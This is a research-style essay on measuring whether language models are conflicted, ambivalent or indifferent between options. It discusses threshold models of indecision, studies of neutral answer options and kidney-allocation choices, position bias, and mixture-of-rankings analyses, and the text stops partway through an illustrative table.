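Conflict between two options is different from ambivalence about either of them. A person may have only good things to say about two job offers and still be unable to choose, because one pays better and the other is closer to home. Somebody who is ambivalent about household robots may find it easy to choose between two that are identical except that one has no camera. Conflict and ambivalence coincide when the choice is whether to do a single thing, such as legalising euthanasia. The reasons for doing it then make up P, and the reasons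 against make up N.

### Two sums and two thresholds

Flanigan and Si assume that people judge options by several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible or protecting their family. Each priority j has a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. Let dⱼ be the amount by which option A beats option B on that priority, from −1 to 1. Standard models of choice combine all of this into one score. Flanigan and Si keep the evidence for each option in a separate sum:

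s⁺ = Σ wⱼ · max(dⱼ, 0)  and  s⁻ = Σ wⱼ · max(−dⱼ, 0).

The total strength of the evidence is r = s⁺ + s⁻, and the balance is k = s⁺ − s⁻. These correspond to intensity and to the net score on a bipolar scale, and Flanigan and Si cite Cacioppo and Berntson's work on attitudes as a close relative of their model. Two thresholds, t and u, then determine the respondent's state:

- *Indifference*: r is below t.
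- *Conflict*: r is at least t, but |k| is smaller than u × r.
- *A decision*: r is at least t, and |k| is at least u × r. The larger sum wins.

Because u multiplies r, conflict depends on the ratio of the two sums. If u is 0.25, the respondent is in conflict whenever the larger sum is less than five-thirds of the smaller.

Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and a respondent gives youth and time spent waiting a weight of 0.5 each. Patient A is much younger (a difference of 0.9), but patient B has waited much longer (0.8). This gives s⁺ = 0.45 and s⁻ = 0.40. If A were only slightly younger (0.10) and B had waited only slightly longer (0.08), the sums would be 0.05 and 0.04. The table sets both thresholds at 0.25 and adds two cases in which only age differs.

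| Differences between the patients | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | k | u × r | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in both directions | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.21 | Conflict |
| Small, in both directions | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Indifference |
| Small, in favour of A only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Indifference |
| Large, in favour of A only | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | Decision for A |

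The conflicted case and the small one-sided case have the same balance, k = 0.05. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to analyse forced choices, the probability of choosing A depends only on k. With the amount of randomness in Flanigan and Si's simulations, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−10k)), or 62% in both cases. Someone torn between two very different patients would therefore choose A as often as someone who sees hardly any difference between them.

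The classification depends a good deal on the thresholds. If t were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the second case in the table would count as conflict, because its total strength of 0.09 would be high enough and its two sides are nearly equal. The theory doesn't determine where the thresholds should be for a language model.

Indifference also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If the two patients are identical, every dⱼ is zero and so is r, even though a life depends on the outcome. The model measures only reasons to prefer one option to the other, so a respondent with no such reasons may still care very much about both patients.

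Some priorities cannot be applied to a single choice. Suppose a respondent cares only that two people end up with equal shares, and is asked who should get the first of two goods. The answer depends on who will get the second. If the respondent averages over the two possibilities, the reasons cancel and both sums are zero, which looks like indifference. If the respondent considers the best case for each person, both sums are high, which looks like conflict. Both labels are wrong, because the question leaves out a fact the respondent needs. Flanigan and Si prove that forced choices about single cases can never reveal how much weight a respondent gives to a priority balanced in this way.

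### What forced answers cost

There is some direct evidence that people get stuck on such questions. Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews from a study by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, in which each participant talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on two or more choices. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud, so 18 is probably an overestimate of how many were really in conflict.

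To measure the harm from forcing an answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people who compared candidates described by five features. A learning algorithm chose the questions and estimated the weight each person gave each feature. The simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model only when they were decided and otherwise used one of three shortcuts, but the algorithm assumed that every answer followed the model. Both thresholds were 0.25, and Flanigan and Si repeated the simulation with 40 random sets of weights.

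The algorithm's estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Flanigan and Si also used the estimated weights to choose among five candidates, and compared the results with the best available choices. The losses in the table are percentages of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss on the worst case |
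|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that favoured one side clearly | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

A developer who only wants a system that usually chooses well might accept these average losses. They are less reassuring to a researcher measuring values, who needs accurate weights. For example, when undecided people followed their most important priority, the algorithm overestimated that priority's weight by 0.13 on average, which would make them seem more single-minded than they were.

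Letting the simulated people report indecision greatly reduced the algorithm's error. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. With forced answers it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the algorithm assumed. An algorithm that let people report indecision but discarded those answers did worst, with an error of 0.34. Forced answers did better only at the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided on most choices.

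Surprisingly, an algorithm that received only "undecided" as an answer learned about as fast as one that received "indifferent" or "in conflict". This is probably because the algorithm already had every feature of both candidates. If the candidates were nearly identical, indifference was the obvious explanation, and if they differed greatly in opposite directions, it was conflict. A researcher who asks a language model about euthanasia has no such list of features and weights, so the result gives little reason to merge the two answers in that case. Flanigan and Si also want to keep them separate because indifference shows where a decision rule could change without anyone minding, while conflict shows which decisions are morally difficult.

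These savings depend on people reporting their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might choose "undecided" to avoid effort, and that the benefit might be smaller if an algorithm did not pick the questions.

### How often models decline to choose

Experiments with language models have produced very different rates of indecision. *Mind the Gap* reported the highest, with neutral rates of 48.2% to 100%. It paired 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and asked models abstract questions, in five wordings, about which value in each pair should take priority. Two answers counted as neutral, one saying that the values deserve equal weight and the other that "it depends" or the model "cannot decide".

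Rates near 50%, at the lower end of that range, are weak evidence of a model's stance. Two of the four options were neutral, so a model that picked letters at random would give a neutral answer half the time. The neutral options were also always C and D, so a tendency to choose later letters would look the same as a tendency to be neutral. Neither problem explains the models that gave neutral answers nearly every time.

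*Mind the Gap* also shows how much the answer options affect conclusions about a model's values. It compared each model's *stated* preferences, from the abstract questions, with its *revealed* preferences, from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model had to choose between two actions. Each choice counted in favour of the values behind the chosen action. The paper ranked the 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

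When both sets of questions forced a choice, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was about 0.2. When the researchers added neutral options to the abstract questions and excluded the neutral answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered neutral options too, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below. Many models then gave so few decisive answers that the ranking of their values was based on very little data.

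*Mind the Gap* attributes the rise to neutral options filtering out weak preferences. That may be part of it, but excluding neutral answers would also remove any pair of values that the model favours strongly and equally. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, throwing away undecided answers gave the worst results. This is compatible with the rise, because the simulations compared estimates with weights known to be correct, while *Mind the Gap* compared two rankings with each other. Two rankings can agree better once the difficult comparisons are removed and still misrepresent how the model handles those comparisons.

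Radharapu and colleagues found that models may take sides simply because they aren't offered a neutral option. They drew questions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. In an initial check, GPT-4o usually picked a side when the prompt did not mention neutrality. They therefore offered a neutral option in the main experiment, and all five models often chose it on controversial and subjective questions.

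The same models were much less neutral as judges. Given two short essays on opposite sides of a question, they usually declared a winner, although they could have called a tie. In another version, a judge scored each essay separately from 0 to 10, and Radharapu and colleagues counted equal scores as neutral. Like split ratings, these separate scores can distinguish two high scores from two low ones. Judges often gave equal scores when both essays were well written. GPT-4o also produced ties when it judged one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", because it gave both answers very low scores. However, the scores were meant to rate the quality of an answer, not to measure the judge's own stance.

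At the other extreme, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models hardly ever declined to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. The study used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of people by Duncan McElfresh and colleagues. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and respondents could choose either patient or flip a coin. People chose the coin fairly often, and at similar rates across most pairs. The only model that did so more than rarely was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it still chose the coin much less often than people.

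Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with other options, one at a time: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Most models remained decisive whatever the wording, but the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No prompt listed these options together, so the experiment shows how wording affects the rate of indecision but not which reason a model would select.

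Further training made models express indecision more often, but not much more accurately. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. None of the models expressed indecision before the training, and all of them did afterwards. However, more than 60% of their undecided answers were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because people differ in when they hesitate. Still, a model can learn to say "flip a coin" at a plausible rate without learning which cases lead people to say it.

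### Why the rates differ

"It depends" is a reasonable answer when a model is asked to choose between privacy and truthfulness in general, because the question describes no specific situation. The kidney questions give the same three facts about each patient and ask for a decision. This difference alone could account for much of the gap between the results of *Mind the Gap* and *Who Gets the Kidney?*.

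The neutral options also mean different things, and each can attract answers for several reasons.

| Study | Option | Possible reasons to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap* | Equal weight or equal preference | Indifference, or strong and equal support for both values |
| *Mind the Gap* | Depends or cannot decide | Missing facts, conflict or ignorance |
| Radharapu and colleagues | Neutral, debatable or both | Any of the above, or a belief that people disagree |
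| Dickerson and colleagues | Flip a coin | Indifference, conflict or a belief that a lottery is fair |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Both patients deserve the kidney | Conflict, or a general principle that everyone deserves treatment |

The coin flip is a particularly ambiguous option. Somebody who sees no difference between two patients can choose it without regret, and so can somebody who firmly believes a lottery is the only fair method. Somebody who is torn may refuse it because they find it monstrous to leave a life to chance, so a low rate of coin-flipping is compatible with a good deal of conflict.

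It is also compatible with no conflict at all. In a separate experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek consistently favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Suppose a respondent gives youth a weight of 0.9 and waiting time only 0.1. The pair of patients that produced conflict earlier now gives s⁺ = 0.81 and s⁻ = 0.08, which clearly favours the younger one. A model dominated by one priority may therefore answer decisively because its reasons for the other option are weak. Without separate evidence about s⁺ and s⁻, a researcher cannot tell such a model from one that has strong reasons on both sides and picks an answer anyway.

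The format of the conversation may also have contributed. In the kidney experiment, models could see their previous answers, and a series of firm choices makes another more likely. When Dickerson and colleagues removed this history, three models became slightly more willing to flip the coin. Raising the randomness of the answers made GPT-4o and one of the DeepSeek models choose the coin almost every time, but much of their text became gibberish, so these choices are not evidence of hesitation.

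Models still differ when the task and wording are the same. On the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*, Llama models mostly chose an action, while several small Mistral models gave neutral answers nearly every time. Differences in post-training could plausibly explain this, especially where a developer's policy favours neutrality on contested subjects. The models in the kidney experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may not show the same low rates.

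### Recognising that someone else's preference is unknown

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of somebody else's preferences and asked questions that sometimes could not be answered from the list. For example, if a person prefers tea to coffee and juice to water, we can't tell whether they prefer tea to juice. A model that says so can look indecisive, but it has reasoned correctly about the person, and its answer doesn't show its own stance on drinks.

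The four models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did much worse when the correct answer was "unknown". In several kinds of question they almost never gave that answer. When comparing two bundles of items, they tended to answer that the person would prefer the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20.

Offering the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. On questions about incomplete rankings, the option improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it even when the list contained the answer. In a harder task where some problems had no solution, giving models an explicit way to say so made them more likely to call solvable problems impossible.

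Hosseini and colleagues could detect this overuse because every question had a correct answer, but there is no answer key for a model's own stance. If adding an option raises the share of neutral answers about euthanasia from 20% to 60%, it may have revealed indecision that forced choices concealed, or the model may simply favor the new option regardless of its stance. Researchers can still check for overuse by including questions for which they know the appropriate option in advance.

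### A set of options

The following set gives each reason for not choosing its own answer. Respondents can also choose option A or option B.

| Reason for not choosing | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Indifference | The options are about equally good, and little depends on which one wins. |
| Conflict | There are strong reasons for each option, and they do not settle the choice. |
| Missing facts | The answer depends on facts that the question does not give. |
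| Ignorance | I do not know enough about these options to compare them. |
| Withholding | I prefer not to say. |

The wording for indifference refers to what depends on choosing one option over the other. Otherwise, no answer would fit the case of the identical kidney patients, whose lives matter greatly but where there is no reason to prefer either patient. A researcher could make this clearer with an example in the instructions.

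It is also easy to confuse a question that omits a relevant fact with a respondent who doesn't know enough to answer. If the question doesn't say how long each patient has waited, even a transplant expert cannot use waiting time to decide. But when a respondent can't say which of two obscure composers is better, a musicologist might be able to. It helps to ask the respondent which fact is missing. A model that chooses "depends" but cannot name a fact that would change its answer probably chose it for another reason.

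A model that picked at random would decline 71% of the time, because five of the seven options are ways of not choosing. Researchers should therefore also run a version with only three answers: A, B and "no choice". If a model declines 30% of the time in the short version and 60% in the long one, the number of options is probably affecting its answers. As with the evaluative space grid, researchers should shuffle the options between prompts and record the probability the model gives each one.

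Some questions can serve as checks because the right option is clear. A model should choose indifference when comparing two paper clips of different colours. It should choose missing facts when comparing two patients if one description is left blank, and ignorance when comparing two obscure composers, provided that it knows nothing about them. To check the option for withholding an opinion, a researcher can instruct the model not to give opinions on a subject and then ask about it.

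Conflict is the hardest to check in this way. A choice that most people find agonizing may be easy for a model with one dominant priority, so if the model doesn't choose "strong reasons for each option", that doesn't show it misunderstood the wording. Split ratings offer a partial check when the choice is whether to adopt a single policy. A model that reports conflict about a carbon tax should also give high ratings to both the tax's favourable side and its unfavourable side. If both ratings are low, the reported conflict, the ratings, or both are wrong.

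None of the studies above gave a model all five options together, and Flanigan and Si tested the distinction between conflict and indifference only on simulated people. We don't yet know whether models would use the options consistently, or whether small changes in wording would change their answers. Models may also choose the conflict option because its wording sounds thoughtful. This would be obvious if a model chose it for the paper clips, but much less so if the model chose it only for famous controversies, where it may be summarising the public debate, as it can with split ratings.

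## What repeated choices can and cannot show

Instead of relying on a model's own reports of conflict, researchers can force it to choose, ask the same question many times and look at how its answers vary. A 50/50 split doesn't by itself show that the model is torn, since an indifferent model could also produce one.

Suppose a model has to say whether a country should legalise euthanasia, and it says yes in 50 of 100 samples. It may be picking at random, either because it is indifferent or because it is conflicted. Or it may argue firmly for legalisation in half the samples and against it just as firmly in the other half, so that each answer looks one-sided on its own.

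Entropy, a common measure of how uncertain a model's answers are, can't separate cases with the same share of yes answers, because it depends only on that share. If p is the share of samples that say yes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50/50.

If a model answers immediately with a single token, every sample comes from the same answer probabilities and differs only by the random draw. A model can firmly favor one option in some samples and the other option in others only if the text before the answer varies, for example because the model writes out its reasoning first and that reasoning supports different options in different samples.

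A model's answers can vary a good deal without any sign of competing views. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict which emoji belonged with a tweet, they gave inconsistent answers to more than half the questions over five identical runs, even with randomness set low. Several emojis often suit the same tweet, so many of these questions were probably close calls.

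### How order and labels settle close choices

When a choice is close, the order of the options may decide it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had seven open models choose between two investment portfolios, labeled A and B, each described by expected return and risk. Every pair appeared twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. A model that responds only to the content should pick the same portfolio both times, so its answer should switch from one letter to the other.

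| Pair of portfolios | Same letter chosen in both orders |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also a higher risk | 14% |
| Both are equally good by the model's own estimated preferences | 42% |

A constant lean towards one slot would explain this pattern. Let g be the strength of a model's preference for X over Y, in log-odds, and let α be its lean towards whatever comes first. The log-odds of choosing X are g + α when X comes first and g − α when it comes second. If α is greater than |g|, the model tends to choose the first option in both orders. If |g| is much larger, the lean is still there but rarely changes the answer.

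*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) interprets the same behaviour as a way of expressing indifference. When offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Across many models, averaging the two orders also improved predictions of held-out choices. But a constant lean predicts all of this without any learned strategy. It also predicts the same answers whenever g is near zero, whether the model has few reasons on either side or strong reasons that cancel out. The example therefore shows that the choice was balanced, but it doesn't rule out conflict, which Mazeika and colleagues did not test for.

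A model may favour an option because of its position or its letter. *GYROval* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. One found that the letter matters more than the position, another found a preference for "A" in 43 models that persisted when the researchers randomised the order, and others found a preference for the last option. Since the direction differs between models, no single correction works for all.

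Written reasoning doesn't reliably remove the lean either. When Buchanan and Foster told four of their models to explain their choice before making it, the estimated lean grew in all four and changed direction in one. For two identical portfolios, their estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the first 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it. For Qwen 3 8B, the figure falls from 58% to 24%.

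The usual remedy is to show each pair equally often in both orders and to assign the labels at random in every prompt, so that no letter is tied to a position. With three or more options, each one, including any neutral option, should appear in every position. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which the model could answer "unknown". The model chose "unknown" for 92.6% of questions when that option came first and for about 95.3% when it came second or third. Moving the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions.

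Balancing the order of the options can hide position bias if the researcher averages the results. A model that always picks the first option will then choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, just like one that picks at random. It is better to report the two orders separately. If the model always chooses X when X comes first and never when X comes second, its choice depends on position. If it chooses X half the time in both orders, position does not explain the result, but the model could be either picking at random or alternating between views.

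Some methods give much steadier results. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites one in which 97% of choices stayed the same when the options changed places. That consistency supports using the method to rank clear preferences. But the remaining 3% may well be the closely balanced pairs, which are the ones that matter for telling ambivalence from indifference.

### How stable survey answers are

Survey questions that ask for a rating have similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that pollsters had also asked in 15 countries. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or by asking for a number instead of the answer's full text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale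 from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues had set the models' randomness to zero, so chance explains little of this movement.

A neutral option can change the conclusion a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from every pair of the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

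Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates the answers. The two results are also compatible with slight leanings that appear only when a model has to choose. The 100% figure doesn't explain why GPT-4o was neutral. It may have had no reason to prefer any nationality, or post-training may have taught it not to rank them.

More recent evidence suggests that average scores hold up when questions are reworded. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded all 18 items of a questionnaire and gave them to eight models ten times each. The average scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the original wording and differed by only 0.15 scale points. This doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues, who changed the order and format of the answers but not the wording of the questions. Averages can also be stable when single answers are not. In the Korean experiment, keeping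 the options in one fixed order changed the overall rate of abstention by 0.21 percentage points, because flips in one direction nearly cancelled flips in the other. A claim that a model is ambivalent about euthanasia rests on one or a few questions, so a stable average over many topics gives it little support.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) recommends against treating a single answer to a political question as a stable belief unless the answer survives changes of this kind. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) quantifies this by adding the spread between repeated runs to the spread between equivalent wordings, then dividing the sum by the spread between models. If those spreads are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, and anything above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio is useful for comparing models, but it counts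 all variation between runs as noise, so a model that alternated between two firm views would fail the check.

Even a stable short answer may not predict what a model writes at length. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values behind five small models' choices in everyday dilemmas with the values that came first when the same models listed arguments. The two correlated only weakly. This may be partly because a choice and an order of arguments measure different things, but lists of different lengths also often agreed poorly with each other.

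### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that some of the variation between samples, so far treated as a nuisance, carries information. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. In one task the models chose the funnier of two jokes. In another they chose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants. The other two tasks were factual, and the models chose the US city with more people in one and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life in the other. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

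Suppose a model ranks all the items on one scale, and a little random noise affects each comparison. If A is above B and B is above C, the distance from A to C is at least as large as either of the shorter distances. A should therefore beat C at least as reliably as the more one-sided of the other two results. This condition is *strong stochastic transitivity*:

if p(A beats B) ≥ ½ and p(B beats C) ≥ ½, then p(A beats C) ≥ the larger of the two.

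For example, if a model picks A over B in 70% of samples and B over C in 80%, it should pick A over C in at least 80%. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, broke this rule on the moral dilemmas. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and a male executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Small violations also arise by chance. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted the best single ranking to each set of choices, simulated 1,000 sets of data from it, and checked whether the real violations were larger than the simulated ones. They were larger in nearly every case, and remained so when each wording and order was analysed separately. This rules out one ranking with independent noise, whatever the exact shape of the noise, but not a model that compares some pairs of people by age and others by occupation,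 or one whose errors on different pairs are related.

The test can't identify indifference, either. A model that picks at random chooses each item over any other half the time, so it satisfies the condition perfectly.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues explain cycles as the result of a model switching between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Three such rankings are enough to produce a cycle. If a third of the samples follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

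Within each ranking, every item has a score. The probability that the model chooses item i over item j is

p = a/2 + (1 − a) × σ(score of i − score of j),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference in scores into a probability, and a is the share of choices made at random. With a score difference of 2 and a set to 0.2, p is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.80. Each ranking, or *component*, also has a weight, which is the share of choices that follow it. The overall probability for a pair is the weighted average across components.

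Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights w as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ w ln w). Two equal weights give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.38.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
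| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

† The fit did not pass all of the checks for convergence.

The figure of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B suggests that one or two rankings describe this model's moral choices badly, but it is not good evidence of five moral outlooks. The procedure allowed at most five components, so a result this close to the limit means the procedure spread the weight almost evenly over all of them. In tests on artificial data, it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, and it failed when random choices dominated.

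At the other extreme, Gemma 4 31B's choices yielded a single ranking, in which the model protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. But its choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain, so one ranking doesn't fully describe them.

Multiple components don't necessarily reflect competing values, because they also appear in factual tasks. For isotope half-lives, DeepSeek-R1 14B has about four components and Qwen 2.5 14B has even more. For city populations, a mistake about Denver explains part of the result. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two of its components and 41st in the dominant one.

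Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", and attribute the components in the moral task to plural values. The fitted model doesn't distinguish the two, and an AI model could be as confused about what follows from being an executive as about the size of Denver. Using several components improved predictions most on the moral dilemmas and on half-lives, so the gain in accuracy doesn't separate values from confusion either. Finding only one component is also ambiguous, since Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model with no knowledge of half-lives may fall back on a single uninformative ranking.

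The mixture was fitted to choices pooled over all four wordings, two of which gave the model a role to play, such as a professional comedian. If the role changed the ranking, that alone could add a component to the mixture.

A component is more likely to reflect a value if it also describes people's choices. In the human data, Chawla and colleagues found that 59% of choices follow a ranking that protects the vulnerable, and 26% follow one that protects people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's ranking correlates at 0.68 with the first of these. Gemma 3 12B has about two components, and neither resembles either human ranking.

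### What the counts cannot reveal

The formula also has a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose half of a model's choices follow one ranking and half follow its exact reverse, with the same a in both. Reversing a ranking changes the sign of every score difference d. Because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, the probability for any pair is

p = a/2 + (1 − a) × ½[σ(d) + σ(−d)] = a/2 + (1 − a)/2 = ½.

Every pair comes out at 50%, however firm the two rankings are. A model that always picks at random, with a = 1, gives the same result. The fitting procedure uses only how often each item beats each other item, so it cannot distinguish the two models.

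The weights don't have to be equal for this to cause trouble. If a share w of the choices follows a ranking and the rest follow its reverse, then, leaving out any other random choices,

p = wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)σ(d).

This is the same formula as for a single ranking with a = 2(1 − w). A model that follows one ranking 80% of the time and the opposite ranking 20% of the time cannot be told apart from a model with one ranking that picks at random 40% of the time. A component count of 1.00 therefore rules out an opposed minority view only if a is also close to zero.

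Another reason not to use a as a measure of indifference is that the behaviour it was included to account for could equally come from conflict. Chawla and colleagues included it because models often refuse to choose, "especially in difficult ethical situations", and may then say that they are picking at random.

Exact opposites are unlikely among 50 varied characters, but any two views that disagree on a yes-or-no question are exact opposites. The limit therefore applies in full to questions such as whether to legalise euthanasia. Researchers who study human feedback have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparisons of two responses can fail to separate hidden groups with different preferences, and that richer feedback is needed, such as comparisons of three.

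### Several judgments from one sample

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) uses invented data about a person who compares each pair of A, B and C 100 times. In one example, the person switches between three consistent rankings. In another, every set of three answers is a cycle. Yet the proportions are nearly the same. A beats B in 66% of cases in both examples, B beats C in 67% or 66%, and A beats C in 33% or 34%. The two examples can be told apart only by looking at the combinations of answers.

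With a model, researchers would collect several linked judgments in each sample. The table compares two models. One alternates between a ranking and its reverse, without errors, and the other picks at random. Both choose each item half the time in every pair.

| Three answers from one sample | Two opposite rankings | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| All three follow the order A, B, C | 50% | 12.5% |
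| All three follow the order C, B, A | 50% | 12.5% |
| Any of the other four consistent orders | 0% | 50% |
| A cycle | 0% | 25% |

Birnbaum's other method suits a single yes-or-no question better. The researcher asks the same question twice within a set and counts reversals. If the respondent has a definite preference throughout each set but answers wrongly with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A 5% error rate therefore produces reversals 9.5% of the time, whether the preferred answer is yes or no, compared with 50% for random picking.

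Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, makes a related case for looking at answers together. Libovický found that a model can agree well with average human answers even when its answers to different questions don't correlate the way people's do.

An indifferent model can look as if it has firm views, because an earlier answer in the same conversation can influence a later one, as with split ratings. The model may pick "yes" at random and then keep to it, because in the text it learned from, people who have just said yes rarely say no in the next line. Over many samples, it would produce two groups of consistent answers and almost no reversals, just like a model with two firm views. In experiments on people, researchers put unrelated questions between the repeated ones and don't let participants look back. This relies on participants forgetting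 their earlier answers, whereas a model's earlier answers normally remain in the text it is processing.

Asking linked questions in one conversation can't solve the problem if the model answers immediately, without written reasoning. Every sample is identical until the first answer, so any link between the answers must come from that first answer. A "yes" that the researcher types in affects later answers the same way as a "yes" that the model sampled.

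A better design uses the model's written reasoning, though there are no experimental results for it yet. The researcher asks the model to write about what matters most in end-of-life decisions, without giving a verdict. Each copy of that text goes into a separate conversation with one linked question, so the answers share the same reasoning but cannot influence one another. The researcher repeats this with 100 fresh texts, balancing the order and labels as before. If the model picks at random only when it answers, two answers based on the same text will agree no more often than two based on different texts. If the text already favors a view, they will agree much more often.

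High agreement would still not be conclusive, because an indifferent model might write down the first consideration that came up and then follow it. One check is to give the model texts that argue from considerations it never raises itself. If its answers follow those texts just as closely, the agreement shows only that the model goes along with whatever reasoning it is given.

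## Changing the question to see whether the stance moves

Researchers can test whether a language model is ambivalent or indifferent by changing the question in a way that should move one kind of stance but not the other. Similarly, correcting one entry separated the two loan applicants who had both scored zero on the bank's formula.

### A small benefit for one option

Philosophers use a small change of this sort to argue that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. That seems wrong to Raz, so the careers were not equally good. R. Duncan Luce presented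 a version of the argument in 1958, Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974, and Ruth Chang named it the *small-improvement argument*.

Philosophers disagree about why the improvement fails to settle the choice. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes three common views of such hard cases: the careers have a correct ranking that we don't know, no comparison between them is true, or "better" is too vague to give an answer. Chang adds that the careers may be "on a par", which is a way of being comparable without being equal. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't show whether the options are incomparable or the comparison between them is vague.

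Much of this dispute doesn't matter for measurement, since on all these views a hard choice may stay hard when one option improves slightly. But the view that we merely don't know the ranking does matter, because a model that stays undecided after the improvement could just as easily be ignorant of how the options rank as conflicted about them.

Messerli and Reuter gave people hard cases and found that a significant majority violated transitivity, the principle that anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. They also found that people did not regard the options in some hard cases as incomparable, which fits parity or rough equality better than incomparability.

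To adapt the test to a model, suppose it advises a town council. The council has to pick one of two shades of grey for the town hall's doors, and it also has to fund either a hospice or a children's clinic. The researcher adds that one option would save the town $10,000. These choice rates are invented:

| Comparison | Shades of grey | Hospice (A) or clinic (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
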